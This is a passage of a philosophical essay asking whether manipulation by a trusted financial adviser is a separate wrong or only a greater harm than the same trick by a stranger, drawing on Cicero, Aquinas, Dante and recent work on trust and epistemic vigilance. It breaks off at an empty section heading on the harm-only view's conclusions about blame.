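# Manipulation by a Trusted Party: A Separate Wrong or a Greater Harm

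## The question and the views to choose between

Manipulation gets people to think or do something by tricking them, pressing them or misusing the way they reason, without forcing them or giving them good reasons. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word to the 1970s, and says that there were few until the 2000s, when work on "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer the chooser) drew more attention to the subject. Most of this writing deals with what manipulation is and why it is wrong. A narrower question concerns who does it. When a friend, a doctor or a financial adviser manipulates someone who trusts them, most people think it worse than the same trick from a stranger, and it is not obvious why. The question now also arises about AI assistants, whose users often accept answers without checking them.

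A stranger telephones a woman and offers her an insurance plan for 2,000 euros. He knows the plan is useless to her because it covers nothing that her present policy leaves out. He tells her that the offer closes at midnight, a deadline he has invented so that she will not take a day to think or ask anybody. She pays. In a second version of the case, the caller is the adviser who has looked after her money for eleven years, and everything else is the same.

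The woman is 2,000 euros poorer in both versions, but the adviser seems to have behaved worse. Perhaps he did her a further wrong by betraying her trust. Or perhaps trust matters only because it makes people easier to cheat, and we have learned to be harsher on those who are well placed to cheat us.

She would probably feel betrayed by the adviser and merely annoyed with the stranger, but her feelings don't settle the question. In *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal*, Jackson (2000) distinguishes genuine betrayals from those that someone only feels, and adds that even an imagined betrayal ruptures trust. That rupture is itself a harm, so someone who thinks that only harm matters can explain her feelings.

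### Manipulation, vigilance, harm and wronging

The false deadline counts as manipulation on almost any account, though there is no settled definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice. Some theorists think such tactics are manipulative because they bypass the target's reason, others because they are tricks, and others because they are a kind of pressure. Each proposal has problems. If manipulation had to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips would not qualify, since the target would almost always notice them. If it were any influence that bypasses reason, then, as Cohen points out, smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview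 would qualify.

A definition in terms of tricking, pressing or misusing someone's reasoning therefore leaves some borderline cases unclear, but the invented deadline clearly fits it. The deadline is a lie, it hurries the woman, and it works only as long as she does not see through it. Cohen's first example of everyday manipulation is an alarm clock that its owner sets ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. The caller creates the same false urgency in someone else, for money.

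Epistemic vigilance is checking whether a speaker is honest and competent before believing them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for this, because anyone who learns from others risks being misled. When the stranger rings, the woman may wonder who he is, what he earns from the sale and why the offer should close tonight, but she may ask herself none of these questions when her adviser rings.

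Trust need not end the checking, though. Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust but as compatible with ordinary trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other walkers not to barge into us but still keep half an eye on them. So the woman can trust her adviser and still check some of what he tells her. How far trust reduces checking in practice is a question of fact, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

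To harm people is to set back their interests, and to wrong them is to violate what one owes them. A thief who takes a purse does both, but either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker by taking his customers, but doesn't wrong him. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary and puts it back wrongs her, even if she never finds out and her life goes no worse for it. If we said he also harmed her, because she has an interest in privacy, we would be using "harm" so broadly that every wrong would count as a harm, and there would be no disagreement left about the adviser.

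### Three views of what trust adds

- The harm-only view: trust makes manipulation worse only through its effects, chiefly by lowering the target's vigilance, so that the trick works more often and costs more.
- The aggravation view: trust makes the same wrong more serious in itself, apart from any effects, without adding a second wrong.
- The separate-wrong view: someone who manipulates a person who trusts them commits a further wrong besides the manipulation.

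Everyone in this dispute can accept that trust often raises the harm of manipulation. The harm-only view is that trust makes manipulation worse only in this way. Even though the woman loses the same sum in both versions, defenders of this view can say that the adviser's call was much more likely to succeed, that he can call again next year, and that she may stop taking advice she needs. But if the two cases had the same effects and risks, they would have to say that the adviser had done nothing worse than the stranger.

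The views differ most clearly in what the adviser would have to apologise for. On the harm-only view, he owes her the same apology as the stranger, for tricking her out of 2,000 euros, plus something for any extra damage her trust allowed him to do (she now lies awake over every other paper she has signed for him, say). On the aggravation view, he apologises only for the trick, but has to admit that it was worse coming from him. He might say something like "I lied to you, and I of all people should not have." On the separate-wrong view, that apology combines two wrongs, because he tricked her and also wronged her as someone who was trusting him. He might make full amends for the trick and still have to answer for the second wrong, whereas the stranger has only the trick to answer for.

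On both the aggravation view and the separate-wrong view, the adviser does the greater wrong when the harm is equal, but the views differ on how trust contributes to it. On the aggravation view, trust multiplies the wrong of the manipulation, so it makes no difference where there is no manipulation. On the separate-wrong view, the adviser commits an additional wrong, which philosophers usually call betrayal or abuse of trust, and which could in principle occur without manipulation.

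### Cicero, Aquinas and Dante

People have long given both kinds of explanation, sometimes together. In *Pro Sex. Roscio* (80 BC, translated by J. H. Freese in 1930), the Roman advocate Cicero defended Sextus Roscius of Ameria against a charge of murdering his father, and spent part of the speech attacking Titus Roscius Capito. The town had sent Capito and nine others to put the family's case to the dictator Sulla. According to Cicero, Capito leaked his colleagues' plans to the man who had taken over the father's estate, used made-up excuses to keep the deputation away from Sulla, and received three farms in return.

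Part of Cicero's argument to the jury rests only on harm. He argues that we can be reserved with strangers but cannot take precautions against a partner, and that the offences hardest to guard against deserve the most severe punishment. The faithless agent injures someone who would have been unharmed if he had not trusted. Nobody can do everything alone, Cicero adds, so a person who breaks such a promise also attacks a safeguard that everyone shares. But he also says that the agent violates two sacred things, friendship and good faith, which is a complaint about what the agent owed.

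One of Cicero's remarks fits both lines of thought. He says that even feeling uneasy about a partner is a breach of duty. If so, the victim lowers his guard because he owes it to his partner, and the cheat exploits something that the partnership required. The lowered guard also explains why the cheating succeeds. But Cicero was an advocate trying to discredit a man, and he had no reason to choose between arguments that both helped his case. We can infer at most that he expected a Roman jury to find both persuasive.

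Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, drew a distinction that Cicero did not need, between circumstances that change the kind of wrong someone commits and circumstances that only make it worse. He discusses it in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, question 18 of the First Part of the Second Part of his *Summa Theologiae*. Theft is taking what belongs to another, and the place where it happens is ordinarily a mere circumstance. But theft from a sacred place is sacrilege, a different kind of sin, because there is a special rule of reason against harming sacred places. The amount stolen matters to reason only if the goods belong to someone else, so a large theft is worse than a small one but is the same kind of sin.

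The same test applies to trust. If trust is like the amount stolen, it matters only by making manipulation worse, and there is no separate wrong. If it is like the sacred place, there is a rule about how to treat people who trust us, and that rule can also be broken without manipulation. There does seem to be such a rule. An adviser who takes a client's fees for years and never opens her file breaks it without manipulating anyone. I think this supports the separate-wrong view, but only weakly so far, because someone still has to show that the manipulating adviser also breaks that rule, and does not just break the rule against manipulation in a worse way.

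In question 73 of the same part (English text in the Thomistic Institute's *Whether carnal sins are of less guilt than spiritual sins*), Aquinas says that a circumstance can make a sin worse in three ways. It can change the kind of sin, as when a fornicator sleeps with another man's wife and so also commits an injustice. It can multiply the fault without changing its kind, as when a wasteful man gives both when he should not and to whom he should not. Or it can increase a fault that is already there, as a large sum does in a theft. Adultery is the model for the separate-wrong view. The wasteful man is a more useful model than the thief for the aggravation view, because his fault grows for a reason other than the size of the loss.

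Aquinas also holds that a sin is graver when kinship, kindness received or any other bond unites the victim to the sinner, which seems to cover someone who has advised the woman for eleven years. His reason is that such a sinner seems to sin against himself. That may explain why the adviser's sin is graver than the stranger's, but it doesn't give the woman the further complaint against him that the separate-wrong view requires.

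Scholars dispute whether question 18 is consistent. Diem, in *Prima Secundae, Q. 18 and De Malo, Q. 2*, argues that Aquinas uses two sets of principles about circumstances there and does not reconcile them. But the conflict Diem describes concerns circumstances that turn a good act bad, and selling someone a useless plan with a lie is already bad. One can therefore use the contrast between sacrilege and a large theft without taking a side in this dispute.

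In Dante's early fourteenth-century *Inferno*, his guide Virgil explains how hell sorts the fraudulent (The World of Dante, *Inferno Canto 11*). Fraud against someone who has no particular trust in the deceiver breaks only the natural bond of love between human beings. Fraud against someone who does trust the deceiver also breaks the bond formed by an "added love that builds a special trust". Traitors therefore lie in the smallest and lowest circle, beneath the flatterers, hypocrites and thieves. This ranking is close to the separate-wrong view because Virgil bases it on the bonds broken and doesn't mention here how much anyone lost.

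Still, even Dante's ranking may depend partly on consequences. Digital Dante's *The Corrupt Society* contrasts him with Aquinas, who thought secret theft less bad than open robbery. Dante reverses the order. On this reading, he does so because secrecy opens the way to other injustices, such as the incrimination of innocent people, and threatens economic stability. The commentary also describes fraud and treachery as sins that deny the trust on which social and political relations rest. A defender of the harm-only view could accept all of this.

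### What depends on the answer

Suppose the woman checks what her adviser tells her as closely as she checks what strangers tell her. She sees through the deadline and keeps her money. Her trust has no effect, and the adviser knew it would have none. If trust matters only through its effects, he deserves no more blame than a stranger who tried the same thing and failed. On the other two views, he can still deserve more.

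The two views also call for different remedies. If trust only added to the loss, then an adviser who repays the 2,000 euros and makes good any further losses is in the same position as a stranger who has done the same. If he also wronged her as her adviser, he owes her something more, and anyone who holds this view has to say what, perhaps an admission or the surrender of his commission. The Roman practice that Cicero describes gives some support to this second view. An agent who made even a small profit from a task entrusted to him had to make restitution and lost his good name, and even carelessness could bring as much disgrace as theft. Cicero ties these penalties to the agent's conduct and does not mention the size of the other party's loss.

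Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether a rule against manipulating people who trust you should require proof of harm. The harm-only view naturally supports requiring proof of loss, or at least of a raised risk of loss. On the other two views, a court has a reason to act even when the plan turns out, by luck, to be worth the money. But someone who holds the harm-only view may still favour a rule without proof of loss for practical reasons, since such losses are hard to prove and people who trust are slow to notice them. So the existence of such a rule, in Rome or today, is weak evidence that its makers believed in a wrong beyond the harm.

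## Establishing the manipulation and the trust

To tell what trust added to the adviser's call, we need to know what would have been wrong with the call without it. The stranger's call is the same act without the trust, and almost everyone would agree that the stranger wronged the woman. But theorists disagree about why. On some explanations, trust is already part of what makes manipulation wrong, so adding it again for the adviser would count it twice.

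### What the stranger did wrong

The woman's loss explains why manipulating her was wrong, but harm doesn't explain well why manipulation is wrong in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target, since manipulating people for their own good can also seem wrong. This is compatible with the harm-only view, which concerns only what trust adds.

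A more popular explanation is that manipulation is wrong because of how it affects the target's reasoning. If manipulators had to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the stranger would not count as one, because the woman did think about his offer, though he made her thinking worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of this kind. On Massimo Renzo's, the manipulator exploits people's capacity to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. The deadline fits this view well. Hurrying would have been sensible if the offer really had closed at midnight, so the stranger was counting on her to respond sensibly to something he had made up.

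Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, rejects all such explanations, which she groups together as the Reasoning View. In her introduction, she traces them to the mistaken idea that manipulating people is wrong when and because it prevents them from acting autonomously. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference. The manipulator influences the target's practical reasoning without giving her additional reasons, but that alone does not wrong her.

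Gibert's argument rests on cases that *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes and disputes. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that the suits' high prices make him willing to pay more for the rest. A negotiator gives her counterpart reverential praise to play on his ego. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will make risky, bad plays. All three manipulators make their targets reason worse. But Gibert thinks that none of them wrongs anybody, even slightly, as long as they do the target no substantial harm and infringe none of his other rights. If she is right, making someone reason worse cannot be what makes manipulation wrong.

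Gibert then has to say which right the stranger infringed. A similar question arises about Molly, who tells Tom truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Molly hopes that Tom, who is not tall, will give up on Sue and go out with her instead. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert brings in a right against being misled while denying a right against being manipulated, and has no general theory of which such rights people have. The complaint is fair in Molly's case but matters less in the stranger's, since we have plenty of reasons unrelated to manipulation to think that people have a right not to be lied to for money.

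The Reductive View also gives us reason to ask whether the adviser infringed more than one of the woman's claims. He infringed her right not to be misled, just as the stranger did. She may also have had a claim of another kind, the kind an adviser infringes by never opening her file. That claim isn't a right against interference, so if his call infringed it too, he wronged her in addition to manipulating her.

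### Parmer's reply

Parmer argues that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that a manipulative act is wrong for that reason alone unless an exception or an exemption applies. In an exception, something more important outweighs the wrong, as when we break a promise to save many lives, though we may still owe the other person an apology. An exemption removes the wrong, so there is nothing to apologise for. For example, knocking people out is wrong by default, but boxers have joined an activity whose conventions allow it. Parmer suggests that negotiation, court advocacy and many games have conventions that allow manipulation, justified by some common good such as the pleasures of the game. Participants give up their claim against manipulation while they are taking part.

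Parmer also doubts that the tactics are as innocent as Gibert thinks. The American Bar Association requires lawyers to be candid in court, referees can penalise rugby players who fake injuries, and some writers on negotiation argue that the parties should not mislead each other or bluff. So people disagree about the tactics, and he takes the disagreement to be about which conventions we ought to have. This doesn't refute Gibert's intuitions, but it makes them a shaky basis for a general theory.

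Gibert objects to the appeal to conventions. A negotiator may flatter the man across the table, but she may not bring up something shameful from his past to make him too embarrassed to bargain well. If he had waived his right against having his reasoning made worse, why would he have waived it only for flattery? Parmer answers that people who waive one right keep the others. If I let you into my house, I haven't given you permission to break the door. So the embarrassed man can complain that the negotiator invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him. This seems to me a good answer.

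His treatment of sales is weaker. He says in a footnote that he would give the same reply as for business negotiation. But a man who goes into a shop for a sweater has not joined a contest the way a boxer has. He knows the shop wants his money, but he may know nothing about the effect of seeing expensive suits first. So if the saleswoman does not wrong him, it may be for another reason.

### Whether trust is part of every manipulation

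Perhaps a basketball player who manipulates an opponent with taunts doesn't wrong him, because nobody led him to lower his guard. He knows she is on the other side and expects taunts, just as a negotiator expects the other party to want better terms. On this proposal, manipulation is wrong only when the manipulator has persuaded the target to lower his guard, or takes advantage of trust that has already lowered it. Trust would then be part of what makes manipulation wrong, and it would make no sense to ask how much wrong it adds.

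The stranger's call is a counterexample. The woman had good reason to be wary of an unknown caller, and he did nothing to earn her trust, but he still wronged her. Emotional blackmail is another, because the target can see what is going on and still give in. Even if the woman trusted the stranger a little, as we trust people in a crowd not to barge into us, trust that is present in almost every encounter can't explain why the adviser behaved worse than the stranger.

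The proposal is more plausible as an explanation of why a tactic that is fine between rivals can be wrong between friends. Suppose the man hires a personal shopper to help him buy clothes cheaply, and she shows him the suits first because she earns a commission on the sweaters. The order affects his reasoning just as it did before, but she seems to wrong him even if the saleswoman didn't. Perhaps this is because he had stopped looking out for sales tricks once he hired her. But we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. Gibert could say that he has rights against the shopper that he doesn't have against a shop, and Parmer could say that no competitive convention covers a man and someone he pays to be on his side.

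The suits case is a problem for the aggravation view. If a shop does nothing wrong by showing the suits first, there is no wrong for trust to aggravate, yet a personal shopper who does the same acts wrongly. Defenders of the view could reply, with Parmer, that the tactic is wrong by default and that the shop has an exemption the personal shopper lacks. But they would then need something like Parmer's account to be true, at least for tactics that strangers may use.

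Patricia Greenspan goes further, suggesting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary with the relationship. If so, the stranger and the adviser do not share a single wrong of manipulation. Each breaks the terms of his own relationship, and we would have to compare those terms.

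These difficulties don't matter for the insurance plan, because the stranger's call is wrong on any of these views. In other cases, we should ask early whether a stranger or an open rival could have used the same tactic without doing wrong. If so, either trust cancelled a permission to use it or the whole wrong comes from the relationship.

### Trust and mere reliance

To trust someone is to rely on them while expecting them to honour what they owe you or have committed to. Mere reliance is counting on something to happen without that expectation. The philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours set their clocks by it. They relied on him, but he would not have let them down if he had stayed in bed one morning.

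The woman certainly relied on her adviser, but philosophers disagree about what she must have been counting on for that reliance to be trust.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier says that we trust people when we rely on their goodwill towards us. Comedians rely on their audiences, and blackmailers rely on their victims, without counting on goodwill. On this account, the woman trusted her adviser if she was counting on his goodwill. If she relied on him only because his figures had been right for eleven years, she was relying on his habits rather than trusting him.

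Karen Jones adds a condition in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). The truster is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, and also expects that he will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that she is counting on him. On Jones's account, the woman trusted her adviser only if she expected him to take care partly because she was depending on him. Cogley argues in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012) that optimism is too weak and that trust requires belief. He imagines a wife who stops checking on her unfaithful husband because she can't put on a brave face for the children while she obsesses about him. She hopes he will be faithful but doesn't believe it, and Cogley says she is gambling rather than trusting him. A client who signs papers without reading them may also be gambling, perhaps because she is too tired to read them or thinks that reading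 them would make no difference.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) argues that trusting someone is relying on them from the "participant stance", the attitude we take towards people we hold responsible for what they do. When they let us down we may feel betrayed, whereas a car that won't start may annoy us but it would be silly to feel betrayed by it. So the woman trusted her adviser if she relied on him in a way that made her liable to feel betrayed by him. On Holton's account, her feelings are evidence that she trusted him, though they don't show that he wronged her.

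Others tie trust to the commitments the trusted party has taken on. In Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (2014), a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and lets you eat the leftovers. You rely on her for food, but you have no reason to feel betrayed if one day she brings less. You may well have reason to if the two of you have made a habit of eating together and she has told you her plans for tomorrow's lunch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley thinks the difference lies in the colleague's commitment, not in her motives or goodwill. On this account, the woman trusted her adviser if she believed that he had committed himself to giving her sound advice and relied on him to do it.

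In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett (2021) agrees that commitment matters but thinks that motives matter too. Suppose Charlie promises to come to dinner with you, forgets, and accepts someone else's invitation to the same dinner. She will turn up as promised, but this is no evidence that she is trustworthy. On Bennett's account, we trust people when we depend on them and expect a commitment of theirs to motivate them. The commitment need not be moral. It can be something they have undertaken or something they value, such as a friendship or a well-run conference. On a stricter version of the account, only what they value counts. The woman trusted her adviser if she expected his concern for keeping his clients' money safe to motivate him to act well.

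On all these accounts she trusted him in the original case, because after eleven years she presumably believed that he wished her well, cared about his work and had undertaken to advise her honestly. But suppose she thought he would cheat her if he weren't afraid of losing his licence. For Baier she would not be trusting him, and Bennett also doesn't count relying on someone's fear as trust. For Hawley she could still be trusting him, since he has made a commitment and she is relying on him to meet it. So in a case like this we have to ask what she thought of him, as well as how long she had been his client.

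Bennett also argues that people can disappoint our trust without wronging us. Andrea and Ben are close friends until she spends a year abroad. When she returns, he has changed, and the friendship fades although he is kind and honest throughout. She had trusted him to go on being her friend, and he disappointed that trust without doing anything wrong. Those who tie trust to what people owe or have undertaken may say that she only hoped he would stay her friend, but either way she has no moral complaint. Likewise, the adviser could upset the woman badly by retiring, but he wouldn't wrong her if he gave her proper notice. So the fact that she trusted him and came to regret it isn't enough to show that he betrayed her.

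### Whom she trusted, and to do what

Trust usually has limits. You might trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this three-place trust because it involves a truster, a trusted party and a task. Trusting your neighbour in general is two-place trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers think three-place trust is more basic. Hawley, for instance, defines trusting someone in general as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they may have. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton reply that trust may be like love, and that we don't explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular thing about her. We don't need to settle this to judge the adviser, since the woman's complaint is about a particular thing he did.

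The client may have trusted the man, his firm or both. Jones holds that we can trust only things with wills, but she counts firms and government bodies as having them (whether software does too is a further question). Suppose the adviser had retired and a new employee the client had never spoken to rang her about the plan. If she believed him because of the firm's name, she would be trusting the firm, and he would be using trust he had done nothing to earn.

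To find out what she trusted the adviser to do, we can start with what he agreed to do, in his contract or in conversation. She may also have trusted him to do things that neither of them mentioned. Bennett holds that people are responsible for meeting someone's trust only if they knew, or should have known, that they were being trusted with something. If you tell a friend about a traumatic event in your childhood, she should realise that it is a secret, but not if you tell her that you are waiting for a bus. The woman never had to tell her adviser that she trusted him not to sell her useless insurance, because anyone who had looked after her money for eleven years would know it.

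Trust in a friend usually covers more than a client's trust in an adviser. According to Bennett, when we trust a friend with a particular thing, we also rely on a more general trust that the friend cares about what matters to us. If the adviser had invented a deadline to get his client to book a table at his cousin's restaurant, he would have manipulated her, but it is not obvious that this would have been worse than the same act by any other acquaintance. It might have been worse if a close friend had done it.

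We can also look at what she checked, though this evidence is easy to misread. Baier compares trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. If you let someone drive your car home and then secretly follow him, you have probably stopped trusting him to do it. But you can buy extra insurance before lending the car to your teenage son and still trust him. Similarly, a client who keeps some savings at another bank may well trust her adviser completely. If she sends all his recommendations to a second adviser for approval, she probably doesn't trust his recommendations, though she may trust him to keep her papers safe.

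### Mistakes about the trust

People mistake reliance for trust when they look only at how much someone depended on another person or how little she checked. The mistake is clear when nobody had undertaken or owed what she was counting on. If a stranger in a café steals your laptop, Bennett says, you can resent it but you have no reason to feel betrayed. You would have a reason if he had promised to watch it while you took a phone call. You might have left the laptop on the table for just as long in both cases, so how carefully you guarded it doesn't distinguish them.

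Another mistake is to stretch the scope of trust, typically within a real relationship of trust. Suppose the adviser honestly recommends a fund and it loses a tenth of its value. The woman may say that she trusted him, but she trusted him to give careful and honest advice, and neither of them could have thought he was guaranteeing the price. The sign of this mistake is a complaint about an outcome, or about a task that he never took on and had no reason to think she was leaving to him.

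A third mistake is to conclude that a confidence trickster trusts his victim. Cogley describes a scene based on Bernie Madoff, the American financier who ran a fraudulent investment business. Madoff tells a victim that he has raised almost enough capital for a wonderful deal and needs her money to complete it. He knows that she is kind, and he believes that she will invest because he is counting on her. He therefore meets Jones's conditions for trusting someone, even after Cogley replaces the optimism they require with belief. But he doesn't trust her. If she refused, he would move on to the next victim, and it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

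Cogley and Bennett both change the definition of trust so that the trickster doesn't count as trusting his victim. Cogley adds that trusters believe the other person owes them goodwill because of their relationship, and a trickster like Madoff knows that his victim owes him no such goodwill. Bennett adds that trusters share the commitment they are counting on. The trickster uses the victim's commitment to her financial security but doesn't share it.

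Anyone who misses this may describe a one-sided relationship as a mutual one. Suppose the adviser had told the woman that he was short of his sales target and was counting on her. He might say afterwards that they had trusted each other and that it had ended badly for both. But only she had trusted anyone, while he, like Madoff, had relied on someone else's kindness.

A trickster can also be a poor example of an untrusted manipulator, because he may have won his victim's trust first. In a passage that Cogley quotes, Madoff entertains clients on his fishing boat and uses his support for charities to build "a network of trust". If we compared the adviser with a swindler who had spent months making friends with his victim, we would find little difference between them and might wrongly conclude that trust adds nothing.

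One could object that clients like Madoff's never had a relationship of trust with him, because his friendship was a pretence. This is awkward for Cogley, who says that people owe each other goodwill as parties to a relationship such as friendship. If there was no friendship, perhaps Madoff owed his clients no more than he owed anyone else, and the more completely a swindler fakes a friendship, the less his victims can complain of. Commitments avoid this difficulty because, as Bennett points out, whether someone is bound by a promise doesn't depend on his psychology. If the adviser undertook to advise the woman honestly, he was bound to do so even if he never cared about her.

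## Working out how much harm the trust added

Someone who holds the harm-only view can accept that the adviser had committed to advising the woman honestly, and still say that his call was worse only because her trust removed most of the protection she has against strangers. The view is strongest if harm is measured by how much loss her trust made likely, including losses that come later or that she never notices, and not just by what she happened to lose.

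### What people check, and what it costs them

According to Sperber and colleagues, people check what a speaker says and whether he is honest and competent. His honesty and competence can vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, you might generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one herself. The adviser is in Joan's position when he sells insurance, so the woman ought to trust him less on this call than when he reviews her savings.

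She may not make that adjustment, because it takes mental effort. People are often willing to make the effort, but they also commonly rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy. These impressions form quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the trustworthiness of faces either after a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and the two sets of judgements correlated at 0.73. The woman's impression of her adviser is based on much more evidence, but most of it comes from watching him handle her savings, which tells her little about how he behaves when he earns a commission.

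People also check what they hear against what they already believe. If the two clash, they can reject the claim or revise the belief, depending partly on who is speaking. When a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, we ignore him. When a man who looks about 22 tells us that he is 29, we correct our guess. Suppose the woman vaguely remembers that her present policy already covers everything in the new plan. If a stranger told her otherwise, she would probably trust her memory, but if her adviser did, she might well decide that she had misremembered. So her trust weakens her check on the claim as well as on the adviser.

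This assumes that people do not believe whatever they hear. If they did, the stranger would succeed almost as often as the adviser, and trust would add little to the harm. Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that we believe first and reject afterwards. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing of interest from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. We can therefore expect the woman to be on her guard when a stranger asks for 2,000 euros.

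It is harder to say how much less she would check her adviser. Sperber and colleagues give no figure, and in 2010 they thought the field most urgently needed research on how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. They do show that she has few other defences once she stops asking about his motives, because people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old.

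### Trust as a reason to believe

Saving effort is only part of the explanation, since the woman might not check her adviser's word even if checking took one minute. Faulkner (2020) argues in *Testimony and Trust* that trusting a speaker can itself make it reasonable to believe him.

Faulkner defends a theory of testimony on which we can treat what people tell us in two ways. We can ask how likely it is to be right, as we would with a thermometer reading, or we can take their word for it, because in telling us something they take responsibility for our believing the truth. The woman is likely to treat the stranger's offer like a thermometer reading and to take the adviser's word.

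Faulkner then has to explain why taking someone's word is reasonable, given that liars also appear to take responsibility for what they say. He answers that trusting the adviser to tell the truth involves thinking well of him. The woman expects him to see her reliance on him as a reason to be truthful. Because she thinks well of him, she presumes that he will act on that reason, and so that the offer really does close at midnight. This presumption is weaker than a belief and less sensitive to evidence, so she can hold it despite some evidence against him. Her belief about the deadline is reasonable whether or not he is honest. It is justified if he is honest but not if he is lying, because then he never took the responsibility he seemed to be taking.

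Defenders of the harm-only view can use this to explain why the adviser's trick works so well. Checking his word takes effort, and the woman would also risk offending a man she has known for eleven years, since people are liable to resent being treated as a mere source of evidence. She risks nothing by doubting a stranger. Faulkner also discusses Arnon Keren's proposal that trusting people gives us a reason not to take precautions against their letting us down. And if it was reasonable for her to believe the adviser, he can't shift the blame to her by saying she should have checked.

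The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that we trust only people we already think trustworthy, or likely to become so if we trust them, and that these background beliefs are what justify us in believing what they say. Faulkner answers that a listener can have plenty of such evidence and still believe something because she takes the speaker's word for it. This dispute matters a good deal to the theory of knowledge but makes little difference to the woman's losses, because she doesn't ask the man to prove that there is a deadline, whether she relies on his record or his word.

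The adviser has a different aim in the conversation. Faulkner (2012), in *Replies*, holds that listeners are basically interested in getting information they need, and speakers in being believed, because that is how they influence others. Keren had objected that the two sides need not be in conflict, because information, unlike money, can be shared without loss. But they clearly conflict over the invented deadline, since the adviser gains if the woman believes it and she gains only if she finds out that it is false.

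### How trust leads to losses

If people more readily believe those they trust, we should expect manipulators to seek trust. Emma Barrett, a psychologist writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says that many crimes involve building the victim's trust in order to betray it, usually for money. Criminals would be unlikely to take this trouble if it didn't help. This is indirect evidence that trust makes tricks succeed more often, though it doesn't show how much more often.

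People who trust also disclose more and risk more. The adviser knows what the woman owns, when her savings mature and that she is afraid of becoming a burden to her children. A stranger would have to guess, and his false deadline might have nothing to do with her worries. Barrett quotes a former undercover police officer who worked constantly to win people's trust in order to use "everything that they've said and done against them". The woman might also let her adviser move 20,000 euros but never risk more than 2,000 on a stranger's advice.

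Even if trust did not make a wrong more likely, it could increase the resulting harm. O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, imagines someone who trusts another person not to steal her laptop and therefore doesn't back up her work. If he steals it, she can complain about the theft and also about the work she lost because she relied on him. O'Neil says that trust can "aggravate" a wrong in this way, meaning that it makes the consequences worse. A defender of the harm-only view can agree with this. O'Neil himself thinks that trust also matters in another way, because the complaint "I trusted you" makes sense even when the truster lost nothing by trusting.

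Trust can also delay discovery. Barrett notes that people often overlook signs of betrayal, or fail to look for them, when they depend on the relationship. A handler may miss signs that an informant is a double agent because the informant's intelligence is so good. The woman may not look closely at the insurance plan because, if she found a problem, she would have to find someone else to manage her money, and the delay gives the adviser time to sell her another plan.

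If she does find out, she may trust other people less. According to *Sensitivity to betrayal and new intimate relationship building in survivors*, a study of people who have suffered violence from a partner, the emotional consequences can persist and affect later relationships. An insurance fraud is much less serious, but the woman might ignore good advice from an honest new adviser, or pay a second one to check everything he says. If she had been checking too little before, though, some of this caution would do her good.

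### The expected loss

We can compare the two calls by multiplying the chance that each trick works by what the woman loses if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the stranger's trick works 10% of the time, the adviser's works 60% of the time, and the plan costs 2,000 euros either way. Suppose the plan also comes with an extra policy costing 500 euros, which buyers can cancel by returning a form within two weeks. If the woman had bought the plan from a stranger, she would have read the papers and cancelled the extra policy. Because she trusts her adviser, she puts the papers in a drawer unread.

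- Stranger: 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 euros.
- Adviser, without the skipped check: 0.60 × 2,000 = 1,200 euros.
- Adviser, with the skipped check: 0.60 × (2,000 + 500) = 1,500 euros.

The skipped check adds 300 euros rather than 500 because it costs her something only if she buys the plan. If she were equally careless with the stranger's papers, that would add only 50 euros to his figure. So dropping safeguards does more damage when the trick is more likely to work, and trust tends to make people both drop safeguards and fall for the trick.

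The adviser's figure would be higher than the stranger's on almost any plausible assumptions. With 2,500 euros at stake, his trick would have to work less than 8% of the time before the expected loss fell below the stranger's 200 euros. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the numbers. If the woman were wary enough that his trick worked only 20% of the time, but still left the papers unread, the expected loss would be 500 euros. The calculation also leaves out any later sales and any harm to her from trusting people less.

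The expected loss measures the risk each man imposed on her when he decided to ring. We should not use it to work out what either man owes her. If she buys the plan, she has lost 2,000 euros to the stranger or 2,500 to the adviser, and that is the sum to repay.

### What the harm-only view concludes about blame

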